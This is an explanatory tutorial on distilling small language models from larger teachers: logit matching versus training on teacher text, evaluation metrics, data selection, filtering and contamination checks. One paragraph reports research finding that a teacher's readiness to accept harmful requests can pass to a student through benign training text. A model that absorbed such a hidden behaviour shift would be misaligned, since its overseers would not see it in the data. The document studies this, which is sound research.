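# What a Small Language Model Can Learn from Text Written by a Larger One

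## What are the ways to teach a small model from a larger one?

Knowledge distillation means training a small machine-learning model, called the student, on the output of a larger or stronger one, called the teacher. Researchers usually do this because a large model needs more memory and computing time for every answer, while a small one that learns enough of its ability can do the same job on a cheaper machine. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, Chaganti (2026) timed a teacher at about 39 seconds per news article and its student at about 0.8 seconds.

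*Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Wen, Shi and Mou, 2025), a conference tutorial, divides the basic methods into two families. Intermediate-layer matching trains the student's internal activations to resemble the teacher's. Prediction matching uses only the teacher's output, either its text or its probabilities, and most work on language model distillation takes this form.

### Tokens, probabilities and training

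A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are whole words where the word is common and pieces of words where it is rare. A tokenizer might keep "beautiful" and "summer" whole but split "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den", to take an example from van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

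$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

These are the next-token probabilities. To write, the model picks a token according to them, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Converting logits to probabilities loses some information, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, point out that logits of 10, 20 and 30 give the same probabilities as logits of −10, 0 and 10 (roughly 0.000000002, 0.00004 and 0.9999), although the teacher's scores are very different in the two cases.

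A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. The usual measure of a model's size is its number of parameters, so "0.6B" means 0.6 billion parameters. Pretraining starts from random parameters and uses enormous amounts of raw text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the actual next token serves as the label, so nobody has to annotate the text. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the total loss.

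Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Van Duijn and colleagues estimate that pretraining a large commercial model may take months, while fine-tuning typically takes minutes to hours. The answers in a fine-tuning set are often gold labels, meaning that people supplied or checked them or that they come from a trusted answer key. Gold labels can still be wrong, and Ba and Caruana give this as one reason a student sometimes does better when trained on a teacher's output than on the original labels, since the teacher may have removed some of the errors.

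### The three routes

Suppose a training example begins "The capital of Tanzania is" and, for simplicity, that each city name is a single token. The gold label is Dodoma, and gold-label fine-tuning pushes the student's probability for Dodoma towards 1. Suppose the teacher gives Dodoma a probability of 0.7, Dar es Salaam (the largest city) 0.2, and all other tokens together 0.1. Logit matching pushes the student towards those same probabilities, including the 0.2 on the wrong city. Training on teacher text uses only the answer the teacher writes. If the teacher samples its answer, it writes Dodoma 70% of the time, and the student's update is the same as with the gold label. It writes Dar es Salaam 20% of the time, and the update then pushes the student's probability for the wrong city towards 1.

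The arithmetic behind this is short. Logit matching usually minimises the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution $q$ and the student's distribution $p$, summed over every position in the text:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

If we know only which token the teacher produced, $q$ becomes 1 for that token and 0 for the rest. The sum then reduces to $-\log p$ of that token, which is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. So training on teacher text is supervised fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote.

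| Route | Training data | Access to the teacher | What the student aims at, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on teacher text | Inputs, with answers the teacher wrote | Its text only | The token the teacher wrote |
| Logit matching | Text from any author, the student included | Its probabilities across the whole vocabulary | The teacher's full distribution |
| Gold-label fine-tuning | Inputs, with answers people wrote or checked | None | The token in the human answer |

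The choice of method often depends on how much access researchers have to the teacher. They call it white-box distillation when they can read the teacher's probabilities and black-box distillation when they get only its text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the black-box case as usual for models offered through a company's paid interface. Plain logit matching also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so that their predictions can be compared. The text used for the comparison can be written by either the teacher or the student.

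Developers can combine these methods freely. For example, a developer with gold labels for part of the data can train the small model on a weighted sum of the gold-label loss and the distillation loss.

### Where the idea comes from

Distillation is older than large language models. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil published a method called model compression. They passed unlabelled data through an ensemble, a large collection of models that predict jointly, and recorded its scores. They then trained one small neural network on those scores instead of the original labels. According to Ba and Caruana, the small networks had 1,000 times fewer parameters than the ensembles and were often just as accurate.

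Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, introduced the name "distillation" and an explanation of why it works. They argued that much of what a large model has learned is in the probabilities it gives to wrong answers. For example, an image classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. From the ratio between the two, the student can learn something about cars, trucks and carrots that it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone. They called these full distributions soft targets. Because the informative probabilities are often tiny, they divided all logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, which flattens the distribution and gives the small values more influence on training. At very high temperatures, this amounts to matching the logits directly, as Caruana's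 group had done.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a student trained to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's probabilities, known as soft targets, with every 3 removed from the student's training images. The student still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Raising a single number in the network, its bias towards answering "3", increased this to 98.6%, though that figure is slightly optimistic because the size of the correction was chosen on the test set. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

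Translation posed a new difficulty because the output is a whole sentence, and nobody can list the probability of every possible sentence. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) got around this by training a teacher, having it translate every source sentence in the training set, and then training the student on those translations exactly as if people had written them. The teacher translated using beam search, which extends several promising partial translations at once and returns the translation with the highest score. Training on teacher text still works this way, though Kim and Rush had built the teacher themselves and could also read its probabilities.

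*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) trained a small model on a larger model's text, without using its probabilities. The Stanford team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model. The data cost less than $500 and the training run less than $100. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers to everyday requests, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89. This near-tie is limited evidence that the models were equally good, because the judges were five of the project's student authors and looked only at single-turn answers. The team also reported that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did, and published an example in which it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. They released Alpaca for academic research only, partly because OpenAI's terms of use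 prohibit using its models' output to build competing models.

### Two meanings of "without labels"

Papers describe both the 2006 method and Alpaca as working without human labels, and they mean different things by it.

In the older sense, the inputs already exist and only the answers are missing. Chaganti sampled 500 news articles, had the teacher write a summary and a set of category labels for each, and discarded six malformed results. The student then trains on the same kind of input it will meet later, but this requires a pool of realistic inputs, which is not always available. Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled recordings for a speech-recognition task, so they reused the teacher's 1.1 million training examples without their labels. The student performed worse as a result, because a teacher's scores are least informative on examples it may have partly memorised.

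In the newer sense, the teacher also writes the inputs. The Alpaca team started with 175 instruction-and-answer pairs written by people, showed some of them to text-davinci-003 as examples, and had it write and answer similar instructions. This method doesn't need an existing pool of inputs, but the range of the training set depends on what the teacher produces when prompted. Van Duijn and colleagues note that such data tends to lack variety and carry over the teacher's errors, even when it starts from human-written examples.

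Both cases still depend on human work, because journalists wrote the articles and somebody wrote the 175 pairs. Testing also requires reference answers to compare against. Chaganti had no gold labels for the test articles, so he used a panel of three other language models as judges, but acknowledged that only human labels could settle the exact values.

### How much of the teacher's ability came across

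A student that gains 20 points has done very well if the teacher was 25 points ahead, and rather less well if the teacher was 60 ahead. Gap recovered puts the gain on that scale:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{base score}}{\text{teacher} - \text{base score}}$$

The base score is the student's score before any training on the teacher's output. For example, if the base score is 40, the teacher scores 80 and the trained student scores 60, the student has gained 20 of the 40 points available, so the gap recovered is 50%. In Chaganti's experiment, the untrained student's summaries passed 56.3% of the checks, the trained student's passed 75.1% and the teacher's passed 88.6%, so the gap recovered was 58%.

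The share of the gap that distillation recovers depends heavily on the starting point. With two or three worked examples in its prompt, the same untrained student passed 70.2% of the checks, and measured from there, distillation recovered only about 27% of the gap. Hinton and colleagues reported that a speech model recovered more than 80% of the advantage of a ten-model ensemble, but their starting point was a network of the same size already trained on gold labels, which is a harder comparison than an untrained student.

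The ratio is also unreliable when the teacher and base scores are close, because it divides by a number near zero. If the base scores 78, the teacher 80 and the student 79 on a test of 100 questions, the student has recovered 50% of the gap, but one different answer from the student could make that 0% or 100%. The gap was similarly small in the same speech experiment, where the word error rate was 10.9% for the small network and 10.7% for both the ensemble and the distilled model. That is full recovery, but of a gap of only 0.2 points between figures reported to the nearest 0.1.

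The formula can also mislead when the teacher scores below the untrained student. One of Chaganti's tasks was to label how deeply an article treats its subject. The untrained student scored 51.2%, the teacher 48.4% and the trained student 42.7%. The teacher and the trained student both scored below the untrained student, so both differences are negative and the formula returns about 300%, even though training made the student worse. Values above 100% can be genuine, because a student can overtake its teacher, but they should be checked against the raw scores. For this reason, Chaganti prints the absolute differences beside every ratio.

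### Agreement is not accuracy

One direct way to measure distillation is to count how often the student gives the same answer as the teacher, but high agreement may just mean that both models are often right. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, call this measure top-1 agreement and treat it separately from accuracy. They illustrate the problem with three independently trained models that score 55%, 75% and 95% on a test. The 95% model is wrong on only 5% of the questions, so the 55% model can agree with it on at most 60%, which is the 55% it gets right plus the 5% where both could be wrong in the same way. The 75% model must agree with it on at least 70%, so it looks like the better copy even though it learned nothing from the 95% model.

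To separate copying from general competence, Stanton and colleagues propose training a second student in the same way from an independent teacher, as a control, and checking how often it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first student does, the first student's agreement comes from general competence.

A student can even become less accurate as it agrees more with its teacher. In one image-recognition experiment, the student had the same architecture as its teacher, and with a small training set it beat the teacher, which it could do only by disagreeing with it. Adding synthetic training images raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy towards the teacher's. With a stronger teacher, an ensemble of three networks, agreement rose and accuracy also rose slightly. So copying helps when the teacher is clearly more accurate than the student would have been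 alone.

The evidence is thinner for language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) found no statistically significant correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance on mathematical reasoning, among students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but it means researchers should not report agreement as a stand-in for maths ability.

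Agreement with the teacher is most easily mistaken for accuracy when there are no gold labels, because the teacher's answers are then the obvious reference. A student graded this way gets credit for repeating the teacher's mistakes and loses points for correcting them. Chaganti's judges instead compared each summary with the full article and never saw the teacher's version as a reference.

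## How is a student trained on teacher text, step by step?

Meta's developer guide *Distillation* describes five steps: collect example inputs for the task, have the teacher answer them, test the student, fine-tune it on the teacher's answers, and test it again. Research teams usually also filter out some of the questions or answers.

Two related open projects provide the most systematic evidence on these choices. For *OpenThoughts* (2025), Guha, Marten and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for maths, code and science. For each variant, they built 31,600 examples, usually with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned the same student, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these examples and averaged its scores on eight benchmarks. They fixed the best option at each step before testing the next, so they tried later choices only in combination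 with the earlier winners.

*OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to agents, which are models that complete tasks by running commands on a computer. Each of its more than 100 experiments used an 8B student and 10,000 recorded attempts by a teacher.

### Collecting or generating the prompts

Where real inputs exist, they tend to work better than invented ones. Kaddour and Liu (2023) compared the two in *Text Data Augmentation in Low-Resource Settings via Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, using a 20B teacher and a much smaller student. When the task was to decide whether one text follows from another, the student scored 60.7% after training on only 5% of the gold-labelled set. Adding teacher-made examples amounting to 80% of the original set's size raised the score to 66.8% when the teacher wrote both inputs and labels, and to 83.2% when it only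 labelled real inputs. Training on the full gold-labelled set gave 86.6%. The difference between generated and real inputs was much smaller when the task was to write the next turn of a dialogue. The student's word overlap with reference answers rose from 20.1 to 37.0 with generated inputs and to 39.6 with real ones.

It seems to matter little whether a person or a model writes the reasoning questions. Guha and colleagues compared 62 sources of questions, some written by people, some by language models, and some by models working from existing text. On maths benchmarks, students scored 58.8 after training on the best model-written source, 58.5 after training on the best human-written one, and 38.6 after training on the lowest-ranked maths source. The researchers found no pattern that would have predicted the good sources, so they had to train a student on each. Raoof and colleagues found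 an even wider spread among 95 sources of agent tasks. On 100 problems from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the student solved 32% after training on the best source and none after training on the worst.

Adding sources does not always help. With the total number of examples fixed, Guha and colleagues got an average score of 41.3 from their two best code sources and 36.4 from the best sixteen. But Raoof and colleagues did slightly better with four sources than with one (18.2 against 16.7), because students trained on their top source learned software repair and little else.

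Choosing harder questions helps more consistently. Guha and colleagues chose questions either by asking a language model to rate their difficulty or by keeping those that drew the longest answers. The better of the two beat random choice by about 4 points for maths data and 6 for code. *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* (2026) reports that difficulty ratings often work better than answer length, but that rating a large pool takes a lot of compute, and that the first tokens of a trace may be enough to identify the hard questions.

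Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Data Loop*, tested difficulty more directly by giving each maths question to a small model four times and keeping those the model got wrong every time. A 7B student trained on 100,000 such questions averaged 44.7, against 37.2 for a random selection and 39.2 for the questions that a scoring model rated most complex. However, counting the failures requires knowing the right answers, so this method needs gold labels before the teacher has written anything.

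### Sampling the teacher's answers

Developers raise the softmax temperature to make the teacher's answers more varied. At temperature 0, the teacher always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding). This gives essentially the same answer every time, so developers who want several answers to one question have to sample instead. Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, used temperature 0 to keep their results repeatable. Kaddour and Liu found that 0.1 worked best for labelling existing inputs and 0.8 for generating new ones, where variety matters more.

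With a fixed number of examples, students score about the same whether the examples come from many questions or few. Guha and colleagues tried 1, 4 and 16 answers per science question, each with three levels of duplicate removal, and all nine combinations averaged between 34.2 and 36.2. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, sampled either 128 answers to each of 500 maths problems or 4 answers to each of 16,000, for a total of 64,000 each way, and kept the correct ones. Students trained on the two sets scored almost the same on five maths benchmarks.

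The balance between adding new questions and adding more answers per question changes as the dataset grows. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), Nvidia researchers built seven datasets of 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. Both methods raised scores, but adding questions raised them more. Raoof and colleagues found that scores plateaued between 31,600 and 100,000 examples when they only added new attempts at the same tasks. Scores kept rising when they had a model reword the 997 distinct tasks in one of their four sources into more than 21,000 variants, though rewording had not helped at 10,000 examples. So repeated sampling is probably a good way to reach tens of thousands of examples, and after that new questions are worth the extra effort.

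Microsoft researchers Jazbec, Xia and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to train a student on fewer synthetic examples in *On Efficient Distillation from LLMs to SLMs*. They noted that existing methods typically required more than 100,000. They tried using feedback from the student to guide what the teacher generated, and including the teacher's step-by-step solutions in the training text. Both changes helped when they tested Mistral 7B as the student on two maths benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). At best, the student needed about half as much synthetic data.

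The training text doesn't have to include the teacher's reasoning. Shirgaonkar and colleagues used a long prompt to make a 405B Llama teacher reason step by step, then discarded the reasoning and trained 8B and 70B students on a short prompt and the final answer. The students therefore gave short answers that took little compute to generate, and on some datasets they matched or beat the score the teacher got with a plain prompt.

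For hard maths and code, much of the benefit seems to come from the reasoning trace. Guha and colleagues trained students on 12,000 examples whose traces averaged about 11,600 tokens, and the average score was 51.4. When they cut the passages where the teacher reconsidered its reasoning, marked by words such as "wait", traces shrank to about 330 tokens and the score fell to 26.3. Dropping examples with traces longer than 8,192 tokens gave 42.3, and lowering the limit to 2,048 gave 34.2. Some of the loss from dropping long traces may come from having fewer examples left. In Raoof and colleagues' agent data, keeping only attempts with at least five turns raised scores even when the total number of training tokens was the same.

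The teacher should also solve each problem without being shown the answer first. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which researchers gave the teacher the correct answer and had it write a justification. Training on these justifications could make the student worse at reasoning, even though every final answer was right.

A teacher that scores higher on benchmarks doesn't necessarily produce a better student. DeepSeek-R1 beat the smaller QwQ-32B by 23 points on JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance questions, and by 8 or 9 points on two other benchmarks. Yet when Guha and colleagues trained a student on each model's answers to maths questions, QwQ's student averaged 44.2 and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 41.6. Raoof and colleagues compared five teachers, and the strongest on their benchmarks, GPT-5.3-Codex, produced the weakest student. A developer would therefore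 do better to train a small trial student on each candidate's text than to pick a teacher from a leaderboard.

### Filtering without an answer key

The simplest filters check only the form of the text. In *MMFineReason* (2026), an image-reasoning project, checks on length and format removed about 1.2% of the traces. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an openly documented maths and search model, lists checks that a rewritten trace is complete, parseable by software, and not a duplicate of another.

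Without an answer key, it is harder to check whether the teacher's answers are right, and one option is to rely on the teacher's confidence. Li, Nag and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Less*, had a Llama teacher label texts and kept the ones where the teacher gave its label a high probability and the student was still unsure. On text from medical papers, the teacher scored 67.1%, a student trained on all the labels scored 69.0%, and a student trained on the selected ones scored 73.5%. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, the filter added only 1.4 points. The method requires the teacher's label probabilities. The team also still used some gold labels, both as examples in the teacher's prompt and to choose the best version of the student.

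Another option is a majority vote, which needs only the teacher's text. Suppose a teacher is right 90% of the time. We ask it each question five times, treat the samples as independent, and keep the answer that at least three of them share. The chance that at least three are right is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.9^{k}\,0.1^{5-k}=0.0729+0.32805+0.59049\approx 0.991$$

The vote is right 99.1% of the time, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to below 1%.

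In practice the samples aren't independent, because they all come from one model and share its gaps and misconceptions. Suppose that on 5% of the questions the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time, and that it is right 94.7% of the time on the rest, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. The vote now gets 99.9% of the rest right but none of that 5%, for a total of 94.9%. Sampling more answers could never take it past 95%. The remaining errors are also hard to spot, since five matching wrong answers look just like five matching right ones.

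Gao and colleagues took 815,300 maths problems that a small model had failed in all four attempts, and had a stronger reasoning model try each one five times. On about 44% of the problems, all five attempts were wrong, so no vote among them could have found the right answer. This figure overstates how often that happens with ordinary questions, because the set was deliberately hard and some items were ambiguous or had faulty answer keys.

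Guha and colleagues tested answer filters by generating 63,200 answers, applying a filter, and training a student on 31,600 of those that passed. For maths, a student trained on a random half of the answers scored 41.6, and one trained on a half that a GPT model approved scored 40.0. Majority voting didn't beat random selection either, and they left answer filtering out of their final recipe. One likely reason the filters didn't help is that they reject more answers to difficult questions, which make better training data.

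### Checking answers against a key

The alternative is to compare each final answer with a trusted answer key, or to run the teacher's code against tests, and discard whatever fails. The student still trains only on the teacher's text, but that text has been selected using gold labels. Papers often describe both kinds of data as teacher-generated, so it's worth checking which kind a result depends on. The OpenThoughts team, for example, checked the maths and code answers in its first dataset, which has 114,000 examples, but did not check answers in its third, which has 1.2 million.

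Only some questions have an answer key, too. Proofs, for instance, have no short answer to compare, so teams that check answers are tempted to leave them out. The evidence on the effect of doing so is mixed. Dropping proofs lowered the student's average score from 41.9 to 39.4 in Guha and colleagues' experiment but raised it from 65.1 to 66.4 in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

Several experiments compared checked with unchecked text:

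| Experiment | Student | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 100,000 maths problems | 7B | 77.0 | 75.0 |
| Guha and colleagues, first OpenThoughts dataset | 32B | 64.5 | 62.1 |
| Guha and colleagues, first OpenThoughts dataset | 7B | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| Guha and colleagues, 16,000 coding examples, with tests written by a language model | 7B | 36.0 | 38.5 |

The differences are two or three points and go in both directions. The last row is the weakest evidence against checking, because a language model wrote the tests and some of them may be bad.

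Yu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 3,000 maths problems, used an answer checker to sort them into 22,222 correct and 25,778 wrong, and trained separate students on each set. The students trained only on wrong answers kept 94.7% of the improvement on maths benchmarks. Adding wrong answers also helped when correct ones were scarce. A 1.7B student trained on 512 correct traces averaged 20.4%, and adding five wrong traces for every correct one raised this to 26.4%.

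Errors could still do harm despite this result. The wrong answers probably came more often from harder problems, and including those problems could have offset some of the damage. The traces also averaged about 1,300 tokens, so most of the text in a trace could be sound even when the last line was wrong. If the teacher's output is only a one-word label, an error is everything the student learns from that example. For long reasoning traces, then, a team without an answer key probably loses little by training on everything, at least with small students.

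### Training on the answer tokens

The fine-tuning itself uses the ordinary next-token loss, usually called cross-entropy, added up over the tokens the teacher wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1$ to $y_N$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, including any reasoning trace. The student reads the prompt, but the loss excludes the prompt's tokens because the student is being trained to answer questions, not write them. With a 50-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the sum has 1,000 terms. At each position, the student predicts the next token from the prompt and the teacher's preceding tokens, rather than from its own earlier predictions.

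Some researchers replace the standard loss, $-\log p$, with $-p$, which puts less pressure on tokens the student finds very unlikely. Yu and colleagues found that $-p$ worked better than the standard loss on short solutions averaging 426 tokens, but much worse on traces averaging about 9,000. They think long reasoning contains more important tokens that are hard to predict, such as the point where the teacher abandons an approach, and that the standard loss is better at teaching these.

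Training normally makes several passes over the data, called epochs. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, scores rose through the fifth epoch and levelled off by the sixth. Guha and colleagues used five epochs for most of their datasets and thirteen for those with fewer than 1,000 examples, because a small dataset gives the student too few updates per pass.

### Testing on held-out gold labels

Developers need the base score to judge the final one, and they must keep the test questions out of the training data.

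The developers should also set aside some benchmarks until they have settled on a recipe. After 1,000 experiments, a recipe may score well partly because its designers kept whatever happened to suit the benchmarks they were using. Guha and colleagues set aside four. On one of them, the US high-school maths competition AIME 2025, their final 7B student scored 53.3%, up from 8.0% before training. On another, a multiple-choice subset of the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam, its score fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. Its average across all twelve benchmarks rose from 24.0 to 55.3.

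Small tests are noisy. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. Guha and colleagues averaged ten runs, which reduces the noise from the student's sampling but doesn't make 30 questions representative of mathematics.

### Common failures and how to spot them

When prompts are repetitive, the student's score usually stops rising as the dataset grows, as in Raoof and colleagues' plateau. Counting duplicates can reveal the problem before training. Gao and colleagues pooled 11.4 million maths questions from published datasets, and only 4.3 million remained after they removed exact copies and questions that overlapped with benchmarks. *Logics-STEM* (2026) computed a short digital fingerprint for each question, which is the same for identical texts, and then used a technique called MinHash to group questions that share much of their wording.

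Truncated traces occur when the teacher runs out of time or reaches its length limit before finishing. Training software can also cut traces, for example when they are longer than the 32,768 tokens that Raoof and colleagues allowed. A student trained on truncated traces may learn to write long reasoning without a conclusion. One warning sign is that the trained student often reaches its own length limit without answering. Developers can prevent much of this by searching for traces that lack a final answer or the marker that closes the reasoning.

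A student that has copied its teacher's errors shares wrong answers with the teacher more often than a control student does, as in Stanton and colleagues' test. Yu and colleagues looked for copied errors by testing students on the same problems whose wrong answers they had trained on. A 4B student's accuracy on those problems rose from about 13% to 34.6%, nearly as high as after training on correct answers (36.4%), so it had not simply memorised the mistakes. Faulty questions can also get into the training data. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) audited 5,440 maths examples from OpenThoughts and kept 3,322 after removing duplicates and items with faulty problems, answers or solutions.

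Checking that a teacher's answers are correct can't catch everything a student copies. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained students on teachers' correct answers to science and maths questions. The teachers differed in how readily they accepted harmful requests, but the training text contained no harmful requests or refusals. The researchers tested whether the teachers' behaviour would carry over anyway, and concluded that distillation can shift how a student behaves.

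Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, are in the training data. A contaminated model typically scores well on older benchmarks and much worse on tests published after the data was collected. Guha and colleagues discarded any training question that shared 13 consecutive tokens with a test question or was at least 75% similar to it character by character. To check the method, they planted 3,092 exact or altered test questions among 3,000 original questions. The method missed 12 of the planted questions and wrongly discarded 1.4% of the originals.

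More heavily rewritten problems can still get past such filters. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) evaluated a student on IMO-AnswerBench, whose designers had rewritten olympiad problems so that models couldn't rely on memory. After training, the researchers found that 15 of the benchmark's problems appeared to come from the same originals as problems in their training set.

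## What is lost when the student sees the teacher's words but not its probabilities?

A student trained on teacher text sees one token at each position and gets no information about the alternatives. If the teacher samples its answers, each token appears about as often as its probability dictates, so with enough text the student can still work out the teacher's probabilities. In theory, then, the student mainly needs more examples to learn the same thing. But developers often have the teacher write its most likely answer instead, and the student can't recover the probabilities from that text in the same way.

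### Sampled text and full probabilities have the same average effect

In the earlier example, the teacher continues "The capital of Tanzania is" with Dodoma at 0.7, Dar es Salaam at 0.2 and everything else, treated here as a single token, at 0.1. Suppose the student currently gives these 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. As before, $q$ is the teacher's distribution and $p$ is the student's.

If the teacher samples token $i$, the student's loss is $-\log p_i$. The average loss over everything the teacher might write is

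$$\mathbb{E}_{i\sim q}[-\log p_i]=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i=\underbrace{-\sum_i q_i\log q_i}_{H(q)}+\underbrace{\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the teacher's distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. It depends only on the teacher, so training the student can't change it. Lowering the average loss on sampled tokens therefore means lowering the KL divergence, which is what logit matching does. In the example, the average loss of 0.887 is the sum of 0.802 of entropy and 0.085 of KL divergence.

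Training works by following the gradient, which lists how fast the loss changes as each logit changes. Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, show that the gradient for each token is the student's probability minus the target probability. With logit matching, the target is the teacher's distribution, so the gradient is

$$(0.5,\,0.3,\,0.2)-(0.7,\,0.2,\,0.1)=(-0.2,\,0.1,\,0.1)$$

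Training moves each logit against its gradient, so Dodoma's logit rises and the other two fall. With a sampled token, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the rest:

| Token the teacher writes | How often | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Dodoma | 70% | (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2) |
| Dar es Salaam | 20% | (0.5, −0.7, 0.2) |
| Everything else | 10% | (0.5, 0.3, −0.8) |

The average of the three gradients, weighted by how often each occurs, is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), the same as with logit matching. But no single sample produces that gradient. When the teacher writes Dar es Salaam, the update moves both city logits in the wrong direction.

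The noise can be large. A single-sample gradient typically lies about 0.68 from the average gradient, which has a length of only 0.24. Averaging over 100 independent samples would reduce the typical error to about 0.07. The noise is much smaller where the teacher is nearly certain. If it gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the typical error is 0.14. The teacher's probabilities therefore add most where several continuations are plausible.

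The same argument applies to whole answers. The KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete answers equals the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over answers that the teacher samples. So training on sampled teacher text approximates logit matching on that kind of text, but not on human text or text the student wrote, where the contexts differ.

A student also rarely sees the same context twice, apart from the prompt, so in practice it has to average across similar contexts. The argument doesn't guarantee that this works well for a small model with limited data.

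### Greedy decoding and beam search break the equality

With greedy decoding, the teacher in the example writes Dodoma every time. The gradient is therefore always (−0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and using more data does not bring its average to (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Training pushes the student toward a probability of 1 for Dodoma, and nothing in the training data shows that the teacher gave Dar es Salaam 0.2.

Sampling at a low temperature has a milder version of the same effect. At temperature 0.5, the teacher's probabilities become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At 0.1, the setting Kaddour and Liu preferred for labelling, Dodoma's probability is above 0.9999. Filtering changes the distribution too, since the student sees only the answers that pass.

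Seeing only the teacher's words is not always a disadvantage. If the teacher's most likely answer is correct but it gives a wrong answer 30% of the time, a student that always gives the most likely answer is more accurate than one that copies the teacher's probabilities. The student does lose information about how uncertain the teacher was. On questions where the teacher's top answer is wrong, it also loses any hint that another answer was nearly as likely.

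Beam search does something similar to whole sentences. The single translation that Kim and Rush took from it for each sentence accounted for an average of only 1.3% of the teacher's probability for German–English and 2.3% for Thai–English. They mention sampling from the teacher as an alternative, but found that the single translation worked well.

"Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation" (Kim and Rush, 2016) compared training a student on its teacher's translations with training it to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. Training on the translations worked better for English–German, with 4 million sentences of data, and about as well for Thai–English, with 90,000. The best student ran 10 times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality. On BLEU, a 100-point score for word overlap with a reference translation, it beat a student trained without distillation by 4.2 points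 with greedy decoding and 1.7 with beam search.

Students trained on teacher translations no longer seemed to need beam search. This is probably because training on one translation per sentence concentrates the student's probability on fewer translations, so picking the most likely word at each step already gives a good sentence.

The two students read different sentences, so the comparison doesn't show that text is better than probabilities. The word-by-word student read the human translations, and half of its loss came from those translations themselves. The other student read the teacher's translations. One of Kim and Rush's variants combined the methods, using the teacher's word probabilities on the teacher's own translations. Later papers on translation use different names for the same methods. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey, lists "soft" and "online" distillation as names for the word-by-word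 method, and "hard" and "offline" distillation for training on the teacher's translations.

### A few sampled tokens per position are nearly enough

Anshumann and colleagues tested a training target between a single token and the teacher's full distribution. They ran the teacher over ordinary web text and, at each position, sampled the next token 50 times without changing the text before it. This produced about 12 distinct tokens per position on average. They then trained the student to match the fraction of samples that went to each token.

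They compared this with top-k truncation, which keeps the teacher's $k$ most likely tokens and discards the rest. Truncation introduces a consistent error, while the errors from random sampling average out. Keeping the top two tokens in the Tanzania example changes the gradient from (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) to (−0.25, 0.07, 0.18), so training pushes "everything else" down nearly twice as hard. The student eventually settles on 0.78, 0.22 and 0, which makes it overconfident about both cities.

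Their largest experiment trained a 3B student on 100 billion tokens of web text, with an 8B Llama teacher. The last column gives average scores on four language-understanding benchmarks, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Target at each position | Loss (lower is better) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next word in the web text, no teacher | 2.37 | 55.6 |
| Teacher's top 12 tokens | 2.50 | 56.6 |
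| Teacher's top 50 tokens | 2.40 | 57.1 |
| About 12 tokens sampled from the teacher | 2.35 | 57.5 |
| Teacher's full distribution | 2.34 | 57.5 |

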